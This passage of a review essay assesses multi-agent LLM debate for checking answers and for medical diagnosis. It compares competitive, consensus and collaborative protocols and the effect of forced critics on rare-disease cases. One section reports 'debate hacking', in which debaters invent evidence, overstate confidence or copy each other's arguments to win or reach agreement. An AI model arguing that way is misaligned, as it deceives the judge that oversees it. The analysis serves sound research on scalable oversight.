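| GPT-4o-mini | Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
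| Llama 3.1 | Mistral Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Competition did worse than the better model alone on every pair. The paper's summary gives a loss of 14 to 45 points on four of the six pairs, but these scores give losses of about 2, 18, 25, 26, 48 and 57 points. The three largest losses came with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In its debates with DeepSeek-R1 about the mathematics answers, GPT-4o-mini flagged only 34 of 140, so it must usually have accepted the argument that GPT-4's answer was correct. When Llama replaced GPT-4o-mini as judge in the debates between those two models, the score rose from 56.4 to 80.2. Much of the loss therefore seems to depend on which model judges.

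Chen and colleagues describe the consensus score as close to the average of the two models' scores. In their main results, it was 1 to 10 points above that average for every pair, but it clearly beat the better model only when GPT-4o-mini was paired with Llama, which is about equally good at this task. When one model was weaker, consensus scored up to 7 points below the better model, probably because the stronger model sometimes gave up a correct verdict to reach agreement. When the models began with different verdicts, which verdict prevailed depended little on which was correct.

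Collaboration scored highest of the three on all six pairs. Its scores ranged from 3 points lower to 4 points higher than those of the better model alone.

### How much of the gain comes from collaborating

A single run can mislead, so Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds on the four pairs that did not include DeepSeek-R1. Collaboration beat competition by 12 to 37 points and consensus by 0.6 to 2.6 points, and its average lead over consensus was statistically significant on all four pairs. It beat the better model alone by 2.1 to 2.6 points on three pairs but trailed it by 1.5 points on the fourth, GPT-4o-mini with Mistral Small. The largest gap by far was therefore between competition and the other approaches.

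Part of that difference comes from skipping the debate when the models agree. They started with different verdicts on only about 25% to 40% of the answers, so collaboration could not overturn a correct verdict on the rest. When competition also skipped the answers the models agreed on, its score rose but stayed below collaboration's on every pair. It also scored below a version of collaboration in which the models debated every answer, so the prompts must matter too.

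The checked quotations, stated confidence and search for weaknesses in one's own argument seem to matter less. Removing all three lowered collaboration's average with Llama and GPT-4o-mini from 86.2 to 85.6, but raised the score on the third task. The paper concludes that the collaborative structure itself explains the advantage, because the reduced version still scores far above consensus, which it lists at 75.4. But the main results give consensus 85.5 with the same models and judge, only 0.1 points below the reduced version.

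Collaboration also used more tokens per answer than competition in this pairing, about 13,300 compared with 11,400. To test whether its gain came only from extra computation, Chen and colleagues compared it with votes that used the same amount. At about 14,700 tokens, collaboration beat a majority vote among 14 samples from GPT-4o-mini and another among 14 samples from Llama. A vote that pooled samples from both models levelled off at an F2 score of about 82 by 28 calls. This is better evidence for debate than most of the exam-question studies provide, but F2 favours flagging and these votes do not. It would also be useful to compare collaboration with a baseline that flags an answer whenever either model does, which takes only two calls.

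The gain also disappeared when both debaters ran on GPT-4o-mini. Collaboration averaged 80.9 and competition 61.2, both below the 82.2 of a single GPT-4o-mini agent. As with copies of one model debating exam questions, the debaters were probably too similar for either to catch what the other had missed.

In a smaller test, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B answered mathematics problems instead of checking another model's answers. On GSM8K, collaboration scored 90.6% with 16 calls per question, and Qwen alone scored 90.8%. On 30 harder competition problems, collaboration solved six and Qwen alone solved four, but with four or eight calls, collaboration solved three and Qwen still solved four. These differences are too small to show that collaboration helps models choose an answer.

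### The game theory behind the protocols

Chen and colleagues explain these results with a model in which the judge weighs evidence perfectly. The judge starts with the two models' first answers and expresses their weight as the logarithm of the odds that there is an error. Each debater's message then adds its log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how much more probable that message is if there is an error than if there is none:

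final log-odds = starting log-odds + A's ratio + B's ratio

Suppose the first answers make an error three times as likely as no error, so the starting log-odds are log 3 = 1.10. Debater A's message is twice as probable if there is an error, which adds 0.69. Debater B's message is four times as probable if there is none, which subtracts 1.39. The total is about 0.41, or odds of 1.5 to 1, so the judge's probability of an error is 60%. Adding the log ratios assumes that neither message depends on the other once the truth and the first answers are known, which is doubtful when the debaters reply to each other.

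In competition, each debater is rewarded only for winning. Suppose both have learned to write equally polished cases whether or not the answer contains an error, so that their messages are equally probable either way. Both log-likelihood ratios are then log 1 = 0, and an ideal judge ignores the messages and has the same error rate as without the debate. Since the judge ignores them, neither debater can gain by writing differently. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Game theorists call it a babbling equilibrium, and they use the term cheap talk for debates like this one, in which messages don't directly affect the players' payoffs.

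In the model of consensus, the judge receives only what both agents accept. Suppose the odds start at 3 to 1 in favour of an error, and one agent has a calculation that favours "no error" by 6 to 1. With the calculation, the odds become 1 to 2 and the judge decides that there is no error. If the other agent disputes the calculation and the group drops it, the odds stay at 3 to 1 and the judge wrongly flags the answer. An ideal judge never does better with less information, and it does worse if the dropped information would sometimes have changed its verdict.

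In the model of collaboration, each debater's objective is instead to send the message that most reduces uncertainty about the truth. The judge sees the whole exchange, including the disagreements. If the messages contain enough new information to change some verdicts, the judge makes fewer mistakes than it would without them.

These propositions are much weaker than the experimental results might suggest. In the model, an ideal judge can always ignore the debate, so competition never makes the judge less accurate. Explaining a loss of 57 points therefore requires the additional claim that real judges are easy to mislead. Likewise, consensus in the model can lose useful information but still does no worse than no debate.

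The ranking also depends on uneven assumptions. The theory assumes the equilibrium that is worst for the judge under competition, but the best one under consensus and collaboration. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that competitive debaters may instead settle into an informative equilibrium, as they seem to have done in the debates of Khan and colleagues and of Kenton and colleagues. The theory's proof that collaboration beats consensus compares a full transcript with a filtered version of it, although agents with different aims would write different messages.

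Most importantly, collaboration beats competition in the theory because the collaborating debaters' goal is to inform the judge about the truth. Prompting a model to seek the truth or to compete does not give it the corresponding goal. Whether a truth-seeking prompt leads to more informative messages needs to be tested experimentally.

### Invented evidence, overconfidence and repetition

Chen and colleagues use "debate hacking" to mean arguing to win or to agree in ways that mislead the judge or hide useful disagreement. They coded the transcripts for three such behaviours. The first is inventing evidence, where a debater misstates what the task requires, for instance by claiming that a problem needed a whole-number solution when the instructions never asked for one. The second is overconfidence, where a debater calls an answer "fundamentally flawed" without enough evidence to justify it.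 The third is repetition, where debaters copy each other's arguments almost word for word instead of checking the answer independently.

Invented evidence and overconfidence were the most common problems in competition, and repetition was the most common in consensus. Collaboration reduced all three, though some overconfident claims remained. In a separate analysis, a rater checked individual claims in answers on which the models had initially disagreed. Collaboration produced the largest share of supported claims, and competition produced the largest share of contradicted ones.

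This fits the theory, but the behaviours may not have caused the wrong verdicts. When debaters compete, one side must always defend a false verdict, so it will tend to make more unsupported claims even if the judge doesn't believe them. Removing the invented claims from the transcripts and asking the judge again would show how many verdicts depended on them.

### Critics that improve a draft

A critic can also return its objections to the writer for revision. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used this method to write medical exam questions from case reports published in 2025. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, turned each report into a patient scenario with three to six multiple-choice questions. A critic on the same model compared the questions with the case report and listed faults in their accuracy or difficulty. The first agent then rewrote the questions, and the cycle repeated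 until the critic judged all of them correct and more than 60% difficult. The researchers discarded any set that had not met this standard after ten cycles.

On 200 case reports, physicians accepted 84.5% of the output when the first agent worked alone and 93.0% when it worked with the critic. They accepted 92.5% of the material other physicians had written. The critic also made the exam harder, reducing the share of questions that all three weaker models answered correctly from 16.5% to 5.5%. The cost per 100 reports rose from $35 to $222, compared with $4,534 for physicians.

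Wang and colleagues did not test a writer that reread the report and revised just as often without a critic, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. Still, their critic had an easier job than a debater that must identify a disease, because it could check each question against a report that already contained the diagnosis and treatment, and could approve a question that had no fault.

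*MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses debate to check facts in long texts. One agent splits a text into single claims, and three others with different roles, such as a scientist, a news author and a critic, decide whether each claim is true. These three can search the web. They speak in turn, discuss the claim in a second round and then vote. For example, one agent accepted the claim that the Pilgrims first landed at Plymouth in 1620, but changed its answer after the other two pointed out that the Pilgrims had first anchored at Provincetown.

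With GPT-4o-mini, this system had the best F1 score, or tied for it, in eight of ten comparisons with two existing single-agent fact-checkers. The comparisons scored true and false claims separately on five datasets. With the stronger GPT-4o and the same debate rules, the system was ahead in six of the ten and behind in four. Ning and colleagues also tried ending the debate as soon as the agents agreed, but this version did less well because a wrong consensus in the first round became final.

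Web search helped more than the second round of debate. On BingCheck, one of the five datasets, the F1 score for detecting false claims was 0.73 with the full system, 0.64 without the second round and 0.57 without search. On another, FacToolQA, the corresponding scores were 0.67, 0.61 and 0.48. The second round on BingCheck mostly reduced false alarms. With it, the agents correctly accepted 86 of the 100 true claims instead of 78, but caught only about two more of the 42 false claims.

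When Ning and colleagues mixed three different models, the scores for false claims fell slightly on all four datasets where they tried it, and the agents misled one another more often. Chen and colleagues found that using different models was essential, but given Ning and colleagues' results, variety alone does not seem to be enough. It probably helps only if some models know things that the others don't know but can recognise as correct.

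### Finding a fault and choosing an answer

Checking a draft is easier in one respect, because a single proven fault can be enough to reject it. GPT-4's word problem fails if it had to have a whole-number solution and does not. Showing that a draft has no faults is harder, because the checker has to go through every requirement.

A mistaken objection can also do more harm when a judge has to choose between answers, because it can lead the judge to replace a right answer with a wrong one. In Wang and colleagues' exam, a false alarm usually meant an unnecessary revision, and the writer could check the case report before changing anything. One of Ning and colleagues' agents, acting as a critic, rejected the claim that the Arctic Ocean covers "about 14.05 million square kilometres" because its sources gave 14.06 to 14.09 million. Two other agents outvoted it, but a judge that trusted the critic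 would have marked a sound claim as false.

In diagnosis, even a true objection may not count against the proposed answer. Suppose only 10% of patients with the proposed disease have a normal blood count, and this patient's count is normal. A critic can correctly object that this is unusual for the disease. But if only 2% of patients with the main rival disease have a normal count, the finding favours the proposed diagnosis over the rival by five to one, and the judge would be wrong to switch because of the objection.

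## A critic that must object, on 302 rare-disease cases

*Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Almasoud, 2026) tested a critic that had to object to every diagnosis, including the right ones. All the agents ran on GPT-5.1, which is newer than the models in most of the experiments above. On 302 rare-disease cases, a single agent scored 48.5%, while a debate between a proposer and this critic, decided by a judge, scored 27.3%.

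*Enhancing diagnostic capability with multi-agents conversational large language models* (2025) had already used the same cases to test an earlier group of doctor agents. Each case comes from a clinical report on a real patient, and the diseases span 33 categories from Orphanet, a rare-disease database. The agents read roughly what a doctor would know after a first consultation: demographic details, medical history, physical examination findings and the first test results. The confirmed diagnosis in the original report was the reference answer.

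### Four arrangements and one scorer

In the baseline, one agent acts as an expert diagnostician and names the single most likely disease.

The hierarchy imitates seniority in a hospital. A resident lists three possible diagnoses, a senior resident rules one out, and an attending physician picks one of the remaining two.

In the specialist arrangement, a pathologist, an internist and a radiologist analyse the case without seeing one another's opinions. A chairman then reads the three opinions along with the case and gives a consensus diagnosis.

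The debate has four steps:

1. The proposer names a diagnosis.
2. The critic looks for evidence in the case that contradicts it, however strong the diagnosis is.
3. The proposer defends the diagnosis.
4. The judge reads the proposal, the criticism and the defence, and gives the final diagnosis.

Almasoud made the objection compulsory to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only what supports a first impression.

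The published steps give the chairman the case data, but the judge's step mentions only the exchange. If the judge never saw the case data, it could not check either side's claims, which would explain some of the loss. But the attending physician's step doesn't mention the data either, and the hierarchy did well, so the published steps may be abbreviated.

GPT-5.1 also scored the diagnoses. It gave 10 points for the reference diagnosis or a recognised synonym, such as Stein-Leventhal syndrome for polycystic ovary syndrome. It gave 5 points for a close relative, such as "muscular dystrophy" when the answer was Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and 0 for an unrelated disease. The rules don't cover a wrong diagnosis that involves the right organ but belongs to a different family of diseases. The final score is the average number of points per case, multiplied by ten to give a percentage.

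| Arrangement | Calls per case | Score | Recall | Reasoning gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 48.5% | – | – |
| Hierarchy | 3 | 50.0% | 54.0% | 4.0 |
| Specialists and chairman | 4 | 49.8% | 51.3% | 1.5 |
| Proposer, critic and judge | 4 | 27.3% | 44.0% | 16.7 |

Because points come in fives, the totals can be calculated from the percentages. Out of a possible 3,020 points, the single agent earned 1,465, the hierarchy 1,510, the specialists 1,505 and the debate 825. The hierarchy beat the single agent by 45 points, or nine half marks. The debate scored 640 points less than the single agent, equivalent to turning 64 exact diagnoses into complete misses.

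Almasoud gives no confidence intervals. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a difference of more than 8 points between two arrangements only about one time in 20, assuming that the scores vary as widely as the scale allows and that the runs are independent. The debate's loss of 21.2 points is far larger than that, but the hierarchy's gain of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance.

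*CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) gives another reason to discount small gains. In a system that ranks possible rare diseases for 1,122 patients, Chen removed agents that had no influence on the ranking and ran the system again. The share of patients whose correct disease ranked first still changed by up to 2.4 points. The hierarchy beat the single agent in 12 disease categories, lost to it in 11 and tied in 10, though Almasoud calls its improvement "modest but consistent".

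### The reasoning gap

The last two columns of the table are meant to separate retrieval failures from adjudication failures. Recall is the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis appears anywhere in the agents' exchange, and the reasoning gap is recall minus the final score. In the debate, recall was 44.0% and the final score was 27.3%, a gap of 16.7 points. Almasoud treats this gap as the share of cases in which the agents considered the right diagnosis and rejected it.

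The problem is that recall and the score credit answers differently. Recall uses strict keyword matching, so a synonym or a closely related diagnosis gets no credit. The score gives full marks for synonyms and half marks for closely related diagnoses. Here are four invented cases, all scored out of 10.

| Reference diagnosis | In the exchange | Final diagnosis | Recall | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
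| Polycystic ovary syndrome | Stein-Leventhal syndrome | Stein-Leventhal syndrome | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Muscular dystrophy | Muscular dystrophy | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Muscular dystrophy | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Duchenne, mentioned only to rule it out | An unrelated disease | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The average gap is zero, even though the judge did not choose the exact diagnosis in either of the two cases where it appeared. In the first case, every agent was right and the gap is −10.

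The published figures suggest that this mismatch matters. The debate's recall is 44.0%, lower than the single agent's 48.5%, even though the proposer starts with almost the same task as the single agent and the critic can mention further diseases. Strict matching probably missed many acceptable diagnoses, so the judge may have rejected acceptable diagnoses more often than the gap suggests.

The 21.2-point loss against the single agent is a better measure, because the same scoring rules apply to both. Comparing the scores of the proposer's first diagnosis and the judge's final one in each case would be better still, but Almasoud doesn't report this.

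If the proposer's first diagnoses did score about 48.5%, the debate must have lost at least 44% of the marks they had earned. The loss would be 44% if the debate corrected nothing, and 54% if it recovered a tenth of the missing marks. At this starting accuracy, the debate would break even if its correction rate were about equal to its subversion rate, so it can't have failed for lack of errors to correct.

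### Doubting a right diagnosis and defending a wrong one

Almasoud describes two failures from the logs. In one, the proposer names the right disease, but the critic, which must object, raises a plausible but irrelevant point that turns the judge against the correct diagnosis. In the other, the critic correctly identifies a disease that the proposer missed, but the proposer's defence persuades the judge to keep the wrong diagnosis. Almasoud gives no count of how often each happened.

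If the judge keeps the proposer's wrong diagnosis, the case scores no worse than it would have without the debate, so this failure can't explain why the debate scored below a single agent. Unless GPT-5.1 was much worse at proposing a diagnosis than at answering alone, the loss must come mainly from the judge abandoning right or half-right diagnoses.

Suppose the proposer correctly identifies hereditary angioedema, a genetic disorder that causes attacks of swelling, and the critic objects that none of the patient's relatives has it. The observation is fair, but some patients are the first in their family to have the disorder.

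Forcing the critic to object also removes a useful signal. Suppose a critic that is free to agree objects to 60% of wrong diagnoses and 20% of right ones. An objection is then three times as likely when the diagnosis is wrong, so a judge that starts with even odds should move to 3 to 1 that the diagnosis is wrong. A critic that must object does so every time, so the fact that it objected should not change the odds. If the judge treats the forced objection like a free one, it will lower its confidence in every diagnosis from 50% to 25%.

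The proposer's defence has the same weakness, since the proposer must defend its diagnosis whether the criticism is good or bad. The judge must therefore decide from the content of the arguments alone. This is hard when both agents run on the same model as the judge and can write a convincing paragraph for either side.

### Easy categories and hard ones

Almasoud reports that the debate lowered scores most in the easiest categories, with losses of about 6 points out of 10 for allergic and childhood rheumatological diseases. The category scores show a loss of 6.00 for allergic diseases but 5.00 for childhood rheumatological diseases.

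With 302 cases in 33 categories, the average category has about nine. We can help infer the exact sizes from the average scores, because the total behind each average is a multiple of five. For bone diseases, the four arrangements averaged 3.85, 5.77, 4.62 and 5.38, which would fit 13 cases with totals of 50, 75, 60 and 70.

| Category | Likely number of cases | Single agent | Debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
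| Allergic | 5 or 10 | 10.00 | 4.00 | −6.00 |
| Hepatic (liver) | 8 | 8.75 | 3.13 | −5.62 |
| Childhood rheumatological | 3, 6 or 9 | 10.00 | 5.00 | −5.00 |
| Bone | 13 | 3.85 | 4.62 | +0.77 |
| Thoracic surgical | 8 | 2.50 | 4.38 | +1.88 |

The debate beat the single agent only on bone and thoracic surgical diseases. The gain amounts to one exact diagnosis for bone diseases and probably one and a half for thoracic surgical diseases, which is too small to show that a forced critic helps with either. The specialists' largest gain, on respiratory diseases, is also weak evidence. They scored 5.00 and the single agent scored 1.43, but if there were seven cases, the difference is only two and a half exact diagnoses. With 33 categories, a few differences of this size are likely to arise by chance. Almasoud recommends choosing the arrangement to suit the type of case, but these results are too limited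 to show which arrangement suits which disease.

Overall, the debate scored below the single agent in 28 categories, above it in two and level with it in three, so the loss is clearly not due to a few unusual categories. If gains and losses were equally likely in each category, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million tries.

The claim about easy categories needs more care because a category that starts at 1.25 can't lose more than 1.25 points, so the biggest absolute losses are bound to be in categories with high scores. Also, if the single agent was lucky in a category, any second run will probably score lower there, with or without a critic. The next table therefore groups the categories by the single agent's score but also gives the average score of the hierarchy and the specialists.

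| Single agent's score in the category | Categories | Single agent | Hierarchy and specialists | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 12 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 4 to 5.9 | 12 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 6 or more | 9 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 3.4 |

The debate scored 38% lower than the hierarchy and the specialists in the hardest group, 44% lower in the middle group and 52% lower in the easiest. Almasoud's pattern therefore holds, but it is weaker than the individual categories suggest. The forced critic did serious harm even on the hard cases, where it had many mistakes to find.

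### What the comparison leaves open

Almasoud acknowledges that the result depends on one model. A stronger model might be better at recognising weak objections, but it might also write more convincing ones when it has to object. Since the critic and the judge ran on the same model, it is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

GPT-5.1 also scored its own answers, which is a smaller concern. Almasoud argues that the reference answers and the rules limit any bias towards its own answers, and that any remaining bias affects all four arrangements equally. This is mostly persuasive, though the scorer could treat a judge's heavily qualified diagnosis differently from a single agent's plain one. Only a very large scoring bias would produce a gap of 21 points, and doctors could check for one by marking a sample of the answers.

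The study's main omission is a condition in which the critic is free to agree. Compared with the single agent, the debate adds a critic, a compulsory objection, a compulsory defence and a judge. Any of these, or some combination, could have caused the loss. Isolating the effect of forced scepticism would require keeping the other steps the same and letting the critic reply that it had found no serious fault. Almasoud's reading of the logs supports the view that the compulsory objections caused the loss, but the scores alone can't establish this.

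The experiment also did not test ordinary peer debate or a majority vote among independent diagnoses. These omissions matter less, because the single answer scored far higher than the debate and used less computation.

### Critics that can agree

Like Almasoud's critic, the "devil" agent in *Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026) must object. It is instructed to rebut every diagnosis that an "angel" agent supports by pointing out over-reaction and repeating that the findings lack significance. The angel is meant to keep serious conditions from being dismissed too early, while the devil is meant to remove incidental findings.

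The closest test of how much a critic should disagree is an older study, *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023), which mainly used GPT-3.5. One of its systems also had an "angel" that answered first, a "devil" that had to disagree, and a "judge". On average across all the question sets, answers were less accurate after the debate than the angel's first answers. Smit and colleagues attribute this to the devil having to contradict correct answers.

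The researchers then told the devil agent to agree with the other agents a set percentage of the time. On 376 medical exam questions, changing this percentage improved the system's accuracy by about 15%, and high agreement worked best. They then applied a 90% setting to all 1,273 questions. The system had been the worst of seven methods on that set, with a best score of 58%, but with this setting it outperformed all the others. The setting also worked with GPT-4 but did not transfer well to Mixtral 8x7B.

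On 50 arithmetic questions designed to make the intuitive answer wrong, the pattern reversed, and a disagreeable devil did better. This makes sense because an objection is more likely to be justified when the first answer is usually wrong. The questions also had only two options, so rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. In an open-ended diagnosis, the critic may correctly reject a disease and still have thousands of others to choose from.

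This experiment comes close to comparing forced and free criticism, but a devil that must agree 90% of the time isn't free either. It may do well simply because it leaves most answers alone. A critic that agrees only when it finds no fault could do better still, since it would concentrate its objections on flawed answers.

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) took 20 right answers from each model and asked, "Are you sure?" GPT-5.2 changed four to wrong answers, while the models that generally accepted correction changed none. In a further test that varied the wording, the harmful changes came from telling the model that its earlier answer was incorrect. When the criticism addressed the reasoning without that statement, neither GPT-4 Turbo nor GPT-5.2 gave up a right answer. Samples this small can miss a real effect, since zero changes in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about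 14%. Still, a critic under forced scepticism always implies that the diagnosis is wrong, which appeared to be the harmful part of the criticism in these tests.

In *Knowing When to Critique* (2025), adding criticism to the prompt for every question made every existing method less accurate. One self-review method's score on TruthfulQA fell by 76%. A system in which a separate agent criticised only the faults it detected scored 94.1% on the same benchmark. That agent also examined a finished answer, whereas the self-review model had to write and criticise its answer in a single step, so the results appear to support selective criticism strongly but do not isolate its effect. The 76% fall is so large that the combined prompt may have disrupted more than the model's judgement.

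Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, designed a medical dissenter that decides whether to speak. It watches a group of doctor agents and objects more forcefully when they agree too readily. On hard medical exam questions, a group of GPT-4o agents scored 36.0% without the dissenter, 45.0% when it used a neutral tone and 50.0% when it adjusted its tone. GPT-4o alone scored 32.0%, so the dissenter had few correct answers to overturn. The researchers did not test a version that had to object every time.

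One of their examples shows how an objection can temporarily mislead a group. The patient has diabetes and kidney disease, and the first team leans towards a drug that protects the kidneys. The dissenter argues for amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, and the team adopts it. When a second team reviews the case, the dissenter decides not to intervene, and the group returns to a kidney-protecting drug. A critic required to object at every stage would have had to object to that plan too.

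The least agreeable debaters in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* were told to reason independently and object when they had grounds, but they were not required to object. In debates between Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B on CommonsenseQA, the pair scored highest, at 82.1%, when both had these instructions. More agreeable combinations scored as low as 79.0%. Independence therefore reduced the accuracy lost to debate, but Qwen alone still did better, at 85.5%.

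In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the critic was free to endorse the proposer's answer. With every pairing of models, it endorsed wrong answers more often than it invented objections to right ones. Removing the duty to object should therefore reduce subversions, but it will also let through some errors that a more suspicious critic might have caught.

Chen's system shows that a critic that is free to agree can be informative about rare diseases. After the system ranks the possible diseases, software checks whether the patient lacks any feature that the top-ranked disease nearly always causes. A critic running on the same model reads the results and confirms, flags or refutes the diagnosis. The top-ranked disease was right in 51.4% of the cases that the critic confirmed and 12.1% of those it refuted.

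It also matters which diagnoses a critic attacks. On these figures, replacing a refuted diagnosis improves accuracy if the replacement is right more than 12.1% of the time, but for a confirmed diagnosis the threshold is 51.4%. A critic that must object attacks both groups alike. Chen's critic only labels the diagnoses and never changes the ranking, so its effect on final accuracy is unknown. It also uses database checks, which Almasoud's critic lacked.

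### Does rarity make forced scepticism worse?

Almasoud tested only rare diseases, so the experiment can't show whether a forced critic affects rare and common diagnoses differently. The other studies of forced or agreeable critics don't compare the two either. A direct test would need rare and common cases that are equally difficult for a single agent, each assessed once with a forced critic and once with one that is free to agree.

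Indirect evidence gives some reason to doubt that rarity alone makes debate harmful. In *An LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Debate System for Mendelian Diseases* (2025), accuracy on rare genetic diseases rose after a debate. Rare diseases may even give a critic more errors to correct. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* tested four models without a critic on one common lung disease and one rare disease, and all four did much worse on the rare one.

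However, rarity could make one kind of objection especially misleading. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

A disease is rare if it affects fewer than one in 2,000 people, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*. Suppose that among patients with a particular set of symptoms, a common disease is 100 times as frequent as a rare one. Before any test, the odds of the rare disease are 1 to 100. A test is positive in 80% of patients with the rare disease and 0.04% of patients with the common one. A positive result is therefore 2,000 times as likely with the rare disease (a likelihood ratio of 2,000), so the odds become:

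(1/100) × 2,000 = 20

The odds are now 20 to 1 in favour of the rare disease, which is a probability of about 95%.

The critic, obliged to find something wrong, objects that the disease is extremely rare and that most patients with these symptoms have the common one. Both points are true, but the calculation already includes them in the starting odds. If the judge treats the objection as new evidence, it multiplies by 1/100 again:

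20 × (1/100) = 1/5

The odds are now 5 to 1 against the rare disease, and the judge rejects a diagnosis that was 95% likely to be right.

The same mistake does little harm when the diseases are about equally common. If the starting odds are 1 to 2 and the likelihood ratio is 40, the correct odds after the test are again 20 to 1. A judge that counts the starting odds twice gets 10 to 1 and still chooses the right disease. Double counting does more damage when the disease is rarer, even if the correct final odds are the same.

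An objection about rarity can also be right. If the likelihood ratio were only 50, the odds of the rare disease after the test would be 1 to 2, so the common disease would still be more likely. A proposer that used only the test result might confidently diagnose the rare disease, and the critic's objection would correct it.

Almasoud doesn't report how often the critic appealed to rarity or how often the judge switched to a more common disease, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from double counting. The choice of cases would exaggerate the effect, because all 302 patients had a rare disease and any objection that moved the judge to a common one led to a wrong answer. In an ordinary clinic, where most patients have something common, the same objection would often be right. A forced critic might still do harm there, because a single agent would probably get more diagnoses right to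 begin with, and the critic could cause the judge to reject them.

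## An optional critic in simulated hospital encounters

Almasoud's agents worked from a fixed case file, so they could answer an objection only with more argument. A doctor can usually ask another question or order a test. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) let an agent do the same and also choose whether to consult a critic.

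Zhang and colleagues adapted their set-up from MIRA, the system described in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*. A physician agent starts with a patient's main complaint. A second agent plays the patient, using a summary of the real patient's history to answer questions. The physician agent can also request examination findings, laboratory results and radiology reports, which software retrieves from the hospital record. After at most ten turns, it submits one diagnosis with its reasoning.

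The 551 cases come from MIMIC-IV, a collection of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. They cover seven conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel), pancreatitis, pneumonia, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and urinary tract infection. These are much more common than the diseases in Almasoud's cases.

The physician agent ran on GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from 2025, and the critic on MedGemma, a model specialised in medicine. Before submitting a diagnosis, the physician agent may send the critic its list of possible diseases. The critic is still a devil's advocate, and it replies with weaknesses in the list or dangerous alternatives, which the physician agent can act on or ignore.

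### A difference of seven cases

The physician agent was right in 88.4% of cases without the critic and 87.1% with it, a difference of about seven cases out of 551.

That is too few to show that the critic did harm. If we treat the two versions as independent samples, the margin of error runs from a loss of about five points to a gain of about two and a half. Both versions diagnosed the same patients, so counting the cases that changed in each direction would give a more precise answer. For example, 8 losses and 1 gain would be unlikely if the critic had no effect, but a split at least as uneven as 20 losses and 13 gains would occur about three times in ten.

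The reference diagnoses are uncertain by a similar amount. Physicians reviewed 181 of the cases and found about eight in which the agent's diagnosis was clinically valid but differed from the hospital record. In one, the agent agreed with the radiology report that the patient had epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of small fatty tags on the bowel. The coding system had no code for it, so the record listed diverticulitis and the agent's answer was counted as wrong.

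The result rules out a loss as large as the 21 points that followed from Almasoud's mandatory critic, which would have been about 116 cases here. But we can't tell from it which difference between the experiments prevented such a loss. Zhang's physician agent could skip the critic, ignore it or order another test, and it was diagnosing more familiar diseases.

The critic also had little room to improve accuracy, which started at 88.4%. To avoid lowering it, the critic would have to correct wrong diagnoses at 7.6 times the rate at which it changed right ones to wrong.

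Pneumonia was a partial exception to the lack of improvement. Every model in the study was least accurate on pneumonia, so the critic had more errors to find. However, only 29 patients had pneumonia, so a single case changes the accuracy by more than three percentage points.

The text of the article gives no figure for how often the physician agent consulted the critic. A net loss of seven would be slight if it did so in every case, but serious if it did so in only 50. Zhang and colleagues list the critic among the study's limitations because its effects varied by condition and it remains unclear when criticism is useful.

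### Five runs instead of a critic

Zhang and colleagues found a better use for extra computation. They ran the physician agent, without the critic, five times on each case and measured how closely its five diagnoses agreed. Software converts each diagnosis into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares every pair of runs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical phrases and lower for unrelated ones:

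agreement = average similarity over the 10 pairs of runs

Suppose four runs return pancreatitis and one returns cholecystitis, and the two words have a similarity of 0.5 (an invented figure). Six of the ten pairs score 1 and the other four score 0.5, so the agreement is (6 + 2)/10 = 0.8.

The agreement score separated right diagnoses from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.860, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probability that the model assigned to the words of its diagnosis separated them less well, at 0.747.

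A hospital could use this score to decide which diagnoses a doctor should check. With a threshold of 0.90, the agent would keep 272 of the 551 cases, or 49.4%, and pass the rest to clinicians. It was right in 98.9% of the cases it kept and 82.4% of the others.

| Group | Cases | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of 0.90 or more | 272 | 269 | 3 |
| Lower agreement | 279 | 230 | 49 |
| All cases | 551 | 499 | 52 |

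The 98.9% is not comparable with the critic's 87.1%, because agreement between runs only identifies the half of the cases in which the agent is rarely wrong and doesn't correct any diagnoses. A doctor still has to review the other half, most of which the agent also got right. In the pancreatitis example, one of the five runs gave a different diagnosis, which was enough to send the case to a doctor.

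Five runs also use about five times as many tokens as one. With three runs, the agent would have kept 51.7% of the cases and made seven errors among them. With ten, it would have kept 46.3% and made one error. The right threshold also depends on the software used to compare phrases. At 0.85, the agent would keep 62.6% of cases with one program and 73.9% with another, but the answers in the larger share were no more accurate.

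In another test, Zhang and colleagues removed the history from the patient agent's instructions, so it had to make up its symptoms. The physician agent's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Agreement also fell sharply, but it still distinguished correct diagnoses from incorrect ones, with an AUC of 0.875. In the pneumonia cases, however, the model assigned higher probabilities to its diagnoses than before, even though they were correct less often.

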